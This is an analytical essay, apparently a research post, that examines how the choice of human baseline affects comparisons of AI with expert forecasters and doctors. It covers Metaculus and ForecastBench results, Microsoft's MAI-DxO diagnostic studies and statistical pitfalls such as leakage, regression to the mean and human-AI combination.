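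The Pros also looked stronger individually than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot on the individual leaderboard. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that only four did so in summer, though Pros still took six of the top ten places. These rankings add up points over all the questions, which penalises bots that leave some unanswered. One bot in the spring contest averaged more points per question than six of the Pros but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

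*Not So Fast* cited Metaculus as reporting that Pros had led AI in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was accurate for 2024 and the first half of 2025, but not for 2026. Metaculus also has a separate leaderboard for general-purpose models that all use the same simple prompt, and in May 2026 the best of these was still about 16 points behind the Pros. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that this leaderboard excludes specialised forecasting systems. It measures what someone would get from a well-known model with little effort, whereas the contest tests the best systems that developers can build.

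Metaculus retests its Pros each season, but it notes that they now use AI models in their work, so the human baseline may rise as AI improves. The results also cover only short-term questions, because every question has to resolve within a few months.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament in which bots compete directly with people. Points accumulate with each answer, and most entrants answer only some of the questions, so a bot that answers everything has a large advantage over a casual participant. The results of Metaculus's own simple bots show the size of this advantage.

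| Cup | Best Metaculus bot, among everyone | Among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In the spring contest, the bot placed in the top 3% overall but in the bottom half among people who took the contest seriously.

Specialised systems have done much better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville reports that a system from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two people. In the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. They finished first and second, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), which made this the first Cup won by an AI.

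A bot can't finish first just by answering more questions than others, because it has to beat everyone who answered them all, but luck might explain a win. The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and the winner of a short contest with hundreds of entrants is usually both skilled and lucky. A team that enters several bots also has several chances to be lucky. A win on its own therefore doesn't show that the winning bot would beat the runner-up next time. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, now thinks they are close, which seems a fair reading of the Cup.

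### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The claim of parity on ForecastBench and the near tie on Metaculus both come from tests that failed to find a difference. This can happen because there is no difference or because the test had too few questions to detect one. With only five questions, for example, a test might well fail to distinguish a superforecaster from someone flipping a coin. The p-value doesn't show which explanation is correct.

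The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows which differences the data can rule out. Metaculus's summer result is weaker evidence of equality than its spring result, even though the gap fell from 1.25 points to 0.26 and the p-value rose to 0.935. Results varied more from question to question in summer, so the data are compatible with a lead of more than six points for the Pros or about six points for the bots. The spring data rule out both. Wilson therefore reports no clear change between the two seasons, and Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

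Showing that two forecasters are equivalent requires deciding how large a difference would matter, then collecting enough data to rule out anything larger. Suppose a client would not care about five points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and giving it 57%. The spring interval, −4.9 to 2.4, just fits within that margin, so the client could treat the two teams as equivalent in that season, but the summer interval does not fit. A client who cared about two points could not call them equivalent in either season. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, puts the Pros ahead by about one point, give or take three.

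ForecastBench's evidence is less precise. On market questions, Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, each with a margin of error of about 0.017. The system's lead of 0.005 has a margin of error of about 0.024, which combines the uncertainty in both scores, so the system could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was 0.020 worse than the superforecasters across all questions, and the institute concluded then that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

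More AI forecasts won't shrink this margin much, because a large part of it comes from the superforecasters' 57 questions. Up to 33 more of their market questions may still resolve, but a new round in which people and machines forecast the same questions would help more. A surprising event would then worsen both sides' scores, and much of its effect on the comparison would cancel out. This is one reason the 2024 round could separate superforecasters from the best model so clearly with only 200 questions.

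Superforecasters may still be ahead, but the same data are compatible with the best AI already being better. Several results since spring 2026 also point that way, though none is conclusive alone. The remaining difference is most likely small compared with the gap a year earlier.

### Why backtests are weaker evidence

Some claims that AI had matched superforecasters were made before the July announcement. Most of them came from backtests, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes are already known. Backtests are attractive because they are fast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that the ideal test is to ask about the future and wait, but this can take months or years, by which time the system may be out of date.

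In a backtest, the system may already have access to the answer. The model might have learned it in training, since developers' stated cut-off dates are only estimates and later stages of training can add newer information. A web search restricted to pages from before the event may still return a page that has been updated since. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome.

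Even a little leakage can reverse a close result. Metaculus considered the claim for a system called AIA Forecaster the most careful of these claims. The system had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. The system's lead of 0.003 was about 3% of the superforecasters' score, so leaks would account for the whole lead if they had turned roughly 3% of its forecasts from average to perfect. If a system reads many search results for each question, leaks could affect that share of its forecasts even if very few of the results contain one.

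Backtests also let developers try different methods after the answers are known. In an evaluation by Phan and colleagues on 177 past Metaculus questions, an AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. The AI scored 0.0999 before the researchers applied a statistical correction to its probabilities, and they did not correct the crowd's probabilities. Another researcher then found that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

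Backtests are still useful to developers, who can use them to compare versions of a system in days. Some systems that did well in backtests later did well on live questions, including one from the company Mantic, which was fifth in the summer Cup in late August. AIA Forecaster also had a live test, on 64 market questions in August 2025. It scored 0.1002, and its developers said that 64 questions were too few to show whether its accuracy differed from the market's.

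## AI diagnosis against doctors, and the conditions the doctors worked under

Microsoft has twice compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *Science* published the second comparison in October 2026. Lapid (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, that the AI was more than twice as accurate as the doctors.

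The AI did about equally well in both comparisons. The doctors scored 20% in the first and 36% in the second, and the increase seems to be largely because doctors in the second comparison could look things up.

### How the simulated cases work

In most tests of medical AI, the model gets a tidy summary of a case and must make a diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint behind the first announcement, that this leaves out much of a doctor's work, which is deciding what to find out. They turned each of 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into a simulated consultation.

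The diagnostician, a person or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. At each turn the diagnostician can ask questions, order tests or give a single final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers the diagnostician's questions. It refuses vague requests, such as "blood work", and does not interpret results. If the original case has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. In early trials it replied "not available" instead, and the diagnostician could infer that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

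Another language model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the model about five, and in four of those they thought its grading was too strict.

MAI-DxO makes an ordinary language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used without MAI-DxO, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of simulated care. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and confirmed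 the diagnosis for $795.

Even so, most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model. On its own, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases. MAI-DxO raised that to 81.9%, or to 85.5% when several simulated panels worked on each case and another panel chose the final answer. According to Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, stronger models also account for much of the improvement in the *Science* study, and the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

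### What changed between the two comparisons

The doctors in the preprint were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four in hospitals. They questioned the same Gatekeeper through a text chat, with no limit on time or tests, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. On average, a doctor completed 36 of the 56 most recent cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each. They solved 19.9% of them, and the best doctor solved 41%.

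Nori and colleagues did not let the doctors use search engines, AI or other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. They also wanted to avoid partly measuring AI, since some search engines now show AI-written summaries. The doctors also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out.

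The *Science* study used the same number of published cases and added 325 records of patients admitted through an emergency department. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that generalists who could consult reference materials solved 36.1% of the published cases. Doctors without references solved 22%, according to Park (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. The last column of the table shows the AI's score divided by the doctors' score.

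| Comparison | AI | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, published cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2026, published cases, no references | 83.2% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, published cases, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 |

Doctors without references did about equally well in both years, so other changes to the test probably made little difference. References seem to account for about 14 points of the 16-point rise in the doctors' score. This assumes that doctors with and without references were otherwise alike and saw similar cases. Doctors vary so much that a small group could easily be a few points stronger by luck. Some doctors may also have found the published case itself, which would exaggerate how much references help with a new patient. But few can have done so, since nearly two thirds of their diagnoses were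 still wrong.

Scores also depended on the type of case. The AI scored three points lower on the emergency cases than on the published ones, while the doctors scored almost eleven points higher. Most emergency patients have more familiar illnesses than the patients in the journal, though these records exclude anyone the hospital sent home. The answer key is the hospital's recorded diagnosis, which is another doctor's judgement and is sometimes wrong.

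The emergency cases also help show whether the AI scored well because the journal's cases were in its training data. In the preprint, most of the 56 cases used to test the doctors appeared after the models' training data ended, and the AI did about as well on them as on the older ones. That check is weaker for the newer models in the *Science* study, whose training data probably extend further. But the emergency records are available only to researchers who complete training and sign a data use agreement, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the benchmark's page, *SDBench*. The AI solved about 80% of those cases too, so memorization is unlikely to be the main reason for its lead.

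### One generalist on a case for specialists

In practice, a generalist would refer most of the journal's patients to a specialist or discuss them with colleagues, but the study included neither specialists nor teams. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases cover too many branches of medicine for any one specialist. They call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range, and ask whether AI should instead be compared with a whole hospital team.

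MAI-DxO imitates such a team, with simulated doctors who challenge one another, while every human doctor worked alone. The comparison therefore can't show whether the AI would beat a generalist who can refer patients. Suppose a generalist solves 36% of the cases and refers the rest, and the specialists solve half of those. Together they solve 68%, compared with the AI's 83%. If the specialists solve three quarters, the total is 84%, slightly above the AI's. Nobody has measured how many of these cases the right specialists would solve under the same conditions.

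A generalist working alone is still a useful baseline for some decisions. Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in remote and poorly resourced places, where a patient may have no specialist to go to. Doctors in the simulation avoid some of the difficulties of practice, since results arrive at once and no patient refuses a test. But they cannot see the patient, wait a week to learn how an illness develops, or try a treatment to find out whether it works.

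The journal publishes cases because they are difficult and instructive, which makes them good for separating strong diagnosticians from weak ones. Older medical benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice, had become too easy for leading models. But none of the 304 patients was healthy or had only a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. In a clinic, false alarms could outnumber correct diagnoses of serious disease. If ten of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, a system that recognises 83% of serious illness will find about eight of them. If it also wrongly diagnoses serious illness in 5% of the others, about 50 people will get a frightening diagnosis and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy.

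### Doctors with search engines and doctors with AI

Google tested the effect of tools directly in a study of AMIE, a language model trained for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the same journal, and they read the whole case instead of having to ask for each finding. Two clinicians read each case, and each first listed up to ten possible diagnoses unaided. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their list using search engines and standard medical resources. The other used those tools and AMIE.

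Unaided, the clinicians included the right diagnosis in their lists about a third of the time. This rose to 44.4% with search and other resources, and to 51.7% with search, other resources and AMIE. AMIE alone got 59.1%. The gain from references was about ten points, not far from the 14 in Microsoft's second comparison. Some of the ten-point gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time, since everyone did the unaided round first. A second look doesn't explain the seven-point advantage of AMIE over search alone, because both groups had one.

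In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a 2026 study, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases of rare bone and joint disease without references, then reassessed the same cases later that day with a language model's suggestions. The study therefore can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second attempt. The test conditions were also stricter than ordinary practice, because a doctor who suspected a rare disease would normally look it up. But the doctors were specialists in the field, and 15 were senior.

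Giving doctors a strong model doesn't guarantee they will do better. In a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

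The doctors who had GPT-4 evidently made little use of its better answers. Some may have asked it narrow questions, as they would a search engine, and others may have stuck to a diagnosis they had already made. In the Google study, clinicians working with the model also did worse than the model alone. An AI's lead over doctors is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will help them.

The same researchers found a larger benefit in a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). It tested 92 doctors on decisions about managing patients, such as whether to start a treatment, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher. These decisions often have no single right answer, so a model may help more by raising considerations a doctor has overlooked than by naming a disease.

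### Emergency patients and working clinics

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model in six experiments, one of them on real emergency patients. On the written cases from the Goh trial, o1 scored 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary references. The doctors' score came from the original trial. Reusing it saved the cost of recruiting new doctors and kept the cases identical, but the doctors and the model took the test at different times.

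For the emergency experiment, the researchers randomly selected 76 patients at a large teaching hospital. The AI and two attending physicians each gave a second opinion based on the written record. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that at the first assessment, when little was known about the patient, the AI's diagnosis was correct or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The 55% is the score of the better of the two physicians.

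The 12-point gap is a difference of nine patients. If the AI and the physician had judged separate groups of 76 patients, the margin of error would have been about 15 points, larger than the gap. Judging the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but one or two physicians are still too few to represent the profession. Unlike the journal's cases, these patients weren't picked for being puzzling, which is an advantage. But neither the AI nor the physicians could see or examine them, and emergency doctors rely on doing both.

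Fewer studies have measured the effects of AI in ordinary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

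OpenAI helped to run the study, so it is not an independent test of the company's model. Its human baseline is still the most realistic of those described here, because clinicians without the tool were treating their own patients under their normal conditions. The study shows whether these clinicians do better with AI, but not whether the AI would outperform them on its own. Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Park.

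### Small groups of doctors

In *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging*, Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 82 studies. Only 14 tested the AI and the professionals on the same images, taken from outside the data used to develop the AI. In those 14 studies, the AI detected 87.0% of disease cases and the professionals detected 86.4%.

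*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviews 81 non-randomised studies of imaging AI. The median comparison group had just four experts, yet 61 of the studies stated in their summaries that the AI was at least comparable to clinicians. If the accuracy of individual experts has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of four experts has a margin of error of about 10 points. A study with four experts could therefore find an AI equal to clinicians when it is better or worse than most of them.

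Small groups of doctors are still common in tests of language models. *AgentClinic*, another set of simulated consultations, tested three physicians under the same rules as the AI, with at most 20 questions or tests per case. The physicians scored 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Eight of the eleven models compared scored within this range, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62.1% to Meditron, an open medical model, at 29.1%. Claude's lead over the physicians' average is therefore weak evidence that it was better at diagnosis.

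*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested ten doctors and an AI agent called MIRA under the same conditions, using records of emergency patients. Four of the doctors were board-certified physicians from a German university hospital, with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other six included a radiologist and ranged from a resident who had just passed the licensing exam to a cancer and blood specialist with 15 years' experience. The results are easier to interpret when the two groups are kept separate, because a single average would depend heavily on how many residents the researchers recruited.

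The same AI systems can look equal to doctors or clearly worse, depending on how experienced the doctors are. In a 2025 review of 83 studies of generative AI, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*, Takita and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between AI and non-expert doctors, but the AI was significantly less accurate than experts. Most of the models they covered are now several generations old, so the review is weak evidence about whether today's AI would still be less accurate than experts.

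### A baseline of medical students

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, used 300 medical students as the human baseline for a psychiatry benchmark. The students, recruited in the Chinese province of Shandong, were close to finishing their training but had no licence to practise. The researchers accurately label the students' result a "medical-student reference", but someone who reads only that the AI passed the "human baseline" could think psychiatrists had set it.

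Lin and colleagues wanted to improve small language models that a clinic could run on its own computers without sending private records elsewhere. On a set of 1,737 questions, students scored 30.85% and the best small model scored 32.35%, a difference of 26 questions. The model's score has a margin of error of about two points from the choice of questions alone, so the model and the students were roughly level.

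The low scores are surprising because the students had almost finished medical school. However, Lin and colleagues had used 13 language models to screen the questions and make the test challenging. If the screening removed questions that models usually answered correctly, it would have lowered the models' scores more than the students'. A small model that matches students on such a test might therefore beat them on an ordinary psychiatry exam. No psychiatrists took the test, so it is unknown how the students or the models would compare with them.

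Students are much easier to recruit in large numbers than specialists, and a group of 300 gives a far more stable average than three physicians, but adding more students doesn't improve the estimate of psychiatrists' ability. Shandong had nearly 440,000 registered patients with severe mental disorders at the end of 2019, 81% of them in rural areas, and community health centres provided their regular follow-up. For a health service deciding whether to use a small model there, the staff of those centres would be a more informative comparison than either students or leading psychiatrists.

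## Whether the choice of expert flatters or penalises AI

A human baseline makes AI look less useful than it is if researchers test people who are better than those who would otherwise do the work. It makes AI look more useful than it is if they test weaker people, or test good people under poor conditions. Either can happen even when the researchers measure everything correctly. For example, an accurate score for a panel of superforecasters is of little help to a charity that would have no forecast without AI.

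### Baselines that are too strong

Designers can raise a baseline by testing only elite performers, by combining several people's answers, or by keeping the best of several attempts.

The effect of combining answers is easy to calculate. Suppose that forecasters have no bias, and that the noise in each one's forecasts has a variance of 0.04, which means they are typically about 20 percentage points off. This variance adds directly to a forecaster's expected Brier score. Because forecasters read the same news, their errors overlap, so suppose that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. For the mean of n forecasts:

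Variance of the mean = individual variance × (correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ n)

| Forecasters averaged | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.0300 |
| 3 | 0.0267 |
| 8 | 0.0225 |
| 39 | 0.0205 |
| No limit | 0.0200 |

A model with a variance of 0.03 is less accurate than the panel of 39 by about 0.01 and more accurate than the panel's average member by the same amount. It is exactly as accurate as the averaged forecast of two people, and less accurate than that of three. Averaging eight people's forecasts provides about 90% of the benefit of averaging 39, but adding more people cannot remove the error they all share.

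When the Forecasting Research Institute announced an update to ForecastBench, one reader called it "a bit unfair" to compare one model with a panel's median, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. The objection is right for a client who would otherwise hire one superforecaster, but a client who would hire a panel needs the panel's score. The objection is also weaker now that some leading AI systems combine forecasts from several models.

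Keeping only the best attempt, as *TasteVal* does for its human experts, adds luck to the baseline. Suppose that a model and a group of equally skilled people all average 60 points on a task, and that their scores vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 10. The better of two human attempts will average 65.6 points and the best of ten 75.4, so a single attempt by the model will trail by an average of 5.6 or 15.4 points, although the model is just as good as the people. The best of six attempts by the model would average about 72.7 points, which would reverse the bias if people had only two attempts. The best attempt is a fair measure only for someone who would commission several pieces of work and keep the best one.

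### Why top performers fall back

Luck also affects baselines made up of people with a record of success. A test score reflects both skill and luck, and the top scorers usually had plenty of both. Only their skill carries over to the next test, so as a group they tend to score closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

Expected score on retest = average + r × (first score − average)

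Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If r is 0.5, the top scorer among ten people will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the first test and 0.77 above it on the second. If r is 0, that person will on average score at the mean on the second test.

Longer tests raise r. If skill explains 5% of the variation in scores on a single question, it explains about 21% of the variation in average scores over five questions and 84% over a hundred. The first superforecasters were selected on a whole year of forecasts, which is one reason they kept their lead.

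A designer who recruits top performers should therefore test them on new questions. Reusing the scores that got them selected would set the baseline too high and make AI look worse than it is. An AI system picked because it topped a leaderboard should also be tested on new questions.

### Baselines that are too weak

Researchers can make AI look better than it is by comparing it with people who are tired, rushed, outside their field or without their usual tools. For instance, the doctors in the first test of MAI-DxO could not look anything up.

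Less obvious cases are common in studies of office work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave short professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited through an online research platform. They earned $15 a task, or $30 if graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7, and spent about 26 minutes on each task on average. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52, while the best models on their own scored above 6. Merali calls the models' scores "superhuman" compared with the human average.

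Merali rejected about 90% of applicants, and nearly half of those who took part had at least five years' experience, so this was not a careless group. Consulting clients, though, normally pay for days of work by someone who knows the company and has colleagues to check the report. The result shows that AI beats a professional's quick effort, but not how it compares with the report a client would have received.

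A baseline measured under poor conditions can still be fair. A tired doctor working alone at three in the morning is the right comparison for a hospital deciding how to cover that shift, even though that doctor poorly represents the medical profession.

### The best people or the people available

The case for comparing AI with top experts is strongest when mistakes would do serious harm and the best people are available. A government deciding whether to go to war can consult its best analysts and pay for a panel of forecasters. Replacing them with a system that only beats the average analyst would make its decisions worse. Ordinary practice can also be too low a standard. The fifteen web practitioners did no better than chance on A/B tests, so a system could beat them and still be useless. An AI that beats the best people under fair conditions will also beat the weaker alternatives, so there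 is less need to argue about whom to test.

Most people, though, can't consult the best expert. A patient may have to choose between a general practitioner next month and a search engine tonight. The other approach is to compare AI with whatever help is available, which One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* proposes as the test. Some hospitals already do something similar. According to the newsletter The Bandwidth, Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham, judges AI tools against the current workflow. She noted that in some cases clinicians make errors in their records about as often as the tools do.

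Suppose specialists diagnose 90% of difficult cases correctly, local doctors 60% and an AI system 80%. Of 1,000 patients, 200 can see a specialist and the other 800 see a local doctor.

| Policy | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI until it matches the specialists | 660 |
| AI for everyone | 800 |
| Specialists for the 200, AI for the other 800 | 820 |

Insisting on the specialists' standard for everyone loses 160 correct diagnoses, compared with 20 when AI is used for everyone. The right baseline therefore differs from patient to patient, even within one health service.

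One danger of the available-alternative standard is that the people who run a service also decide what is available. A hospital that cuts its night staff makes any AI look better by comparison, and could then cite that result as a reason not to hire. The comparison should therefore also include any better human service that is affordable.

### Accuracy is not the same as usefulness

Even when AI is compared with the right experts, accuracy is only part of what matters. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A slightly worse forecast that arrives in minutes is more useful if the decision is due tomorrow, or if there are a thousand small decisions to make.

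The questions people most need answered may also differ from those in the test. A minister, for example, wants to know how a policy would change the crime rate, which requires comparing forecasts with and without the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026, and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

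An average can also hide rare, severe mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a person makes 50 mistakes costing £1,000 each, or £50,000 in total. An AI system makes only 20, but one of them costs £100,000, so its total is £119,000. The AI system is more accurate but does more than twice as much damage. If such a mistake happens once in 1,000 cases, a test with 200 cases has about an 82% chance of including no such mistake.

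Errors matter more when many people share them. If two doctors each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it in the same patient is 1%. If both rely on the same model, and the model misses the disease in 10% of these patients, the chance stays at 10% and the second opinion adds nothing. People and AI can also share errors, and then asking both doesn't help. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI had solved one by the autumn.

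### When a less accurate model is still useful

A model that loses to a human baseline can still improve the baseline's forecasts when the two are averaged. The model with a variance of 0.03 lost to the panel of 39, which had a variance of 0.0205. If their errors were uncorrelated, a plain average of the two forecasts would have a variance of about 0.013. The average would beat the panel as long as the correlation between their errors was below about 0.64.

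Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, separate these two questions. "Replacement advantage" is how much more accurate the model is than the existing forecast. "Combination value" is how much the existing forecast improves when someone adjusts it towards or away from the model's:

Combined forecast = existing forecast + w × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

The best weight, w, depends on whether the model differs from the crowd in the right direction. If the model tends to be higher than the crowd when the crowd is too low, and lower when the crowd is too high, w is positive and the model helps, however inaccurate it is by itself.

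Tiwari and colleagues tested four fairly weak language models, without web search, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Yet adding all four models to those forecasts improved their score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732. In the markets and crowds with the least participation, the models' combined weight averaged about 0.20, which would move a crowd forecast of 70% to 67% if the models' forecast were 55%. In the markets and crowds with the most participation, the weight was 0.03. On Polymarket, the true gain could easily be zero.

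The models worked without seeing the existing forecast. Showing it to them roughly halved the benefit of combining their forecasts with it, presumably because they copied part of it. This is a practical reason to ask for an AI's opinion before telling it one's own.

These forecasts were about past events, so a model may already have had access to the outcomes. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar but not statistically significant. Tiwari and colleagues also caution that a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a case that supports this, in which a bakery used AI to help predict the next day's sales. Its forecasts improved and it threw away less food, but it also sold less. One possible reason is that a bakery that bakes close to the expected demand, rather than too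 much, will often run out and have to turn customers away.

### An experiment with forecasting assistants

Combining forecasts with a formula is one thing, and getting people to use an AI's advice well is another. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested this in November 2023. They recruited people online and asked them to predict six numbers for the end of December, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble and the number of refugees and migrants crossing the Mediterranean. The final sample was 991 people, randomly divided into three groups:

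- One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster.
- Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates.
- The control group had a much weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced participants' average errors compared with the control group, the good assistant by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is odd, because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions, and on one it was off by 471%.

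A question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, may explain this. Many people seem to have given the price of bitcoin instead, which is a far smaller number. The biased assistant pushed its users towards much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer. Without this question, errors fell by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one. But the researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the results.

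The experiment also shows how advice can help individuals while making the group's median forecast worse. Without the bitcoin question, individuals with the biased assistant did better than those in the control group, but their median forecast had almost twice the error (0.28 against 0.15). The assistant probably kept some people from guessing wildly but pulled many others towards the same wrong number, and taking the median doesn't correct a shared error. With the bitcoin question included, the group with the biased assistant had the best median, so six questions are too few to establish whether the advice harms the group's forecast.

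Schoenegger and colleagues gave every participant an assistant so that everyone would engage with the questions equally. The 24–28% therefore measures the advantage of using a good model over a poor one, not over working alone.

### How people and AI do together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 other experiments that included people working alone. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents collect and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

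| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI usually do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 review found a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people were stronger and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The newer comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

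People can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Merali found the opposite problem. People improved drafts from weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, to about 4.3. Drafts from the strongest models scored 5 to 6 alone but also ended up at about 4.3, so people must have made them worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. Each year of model progress did cut the time per task by about 8%. An employer could conclude that newer models make staff faster but not better, even though the models were improving quickly.

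An average can also hide large differences in how people use AI. In a pilot study reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had 77 people forecast questions from Polymarket, then sorted the participants who had AI by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
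| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

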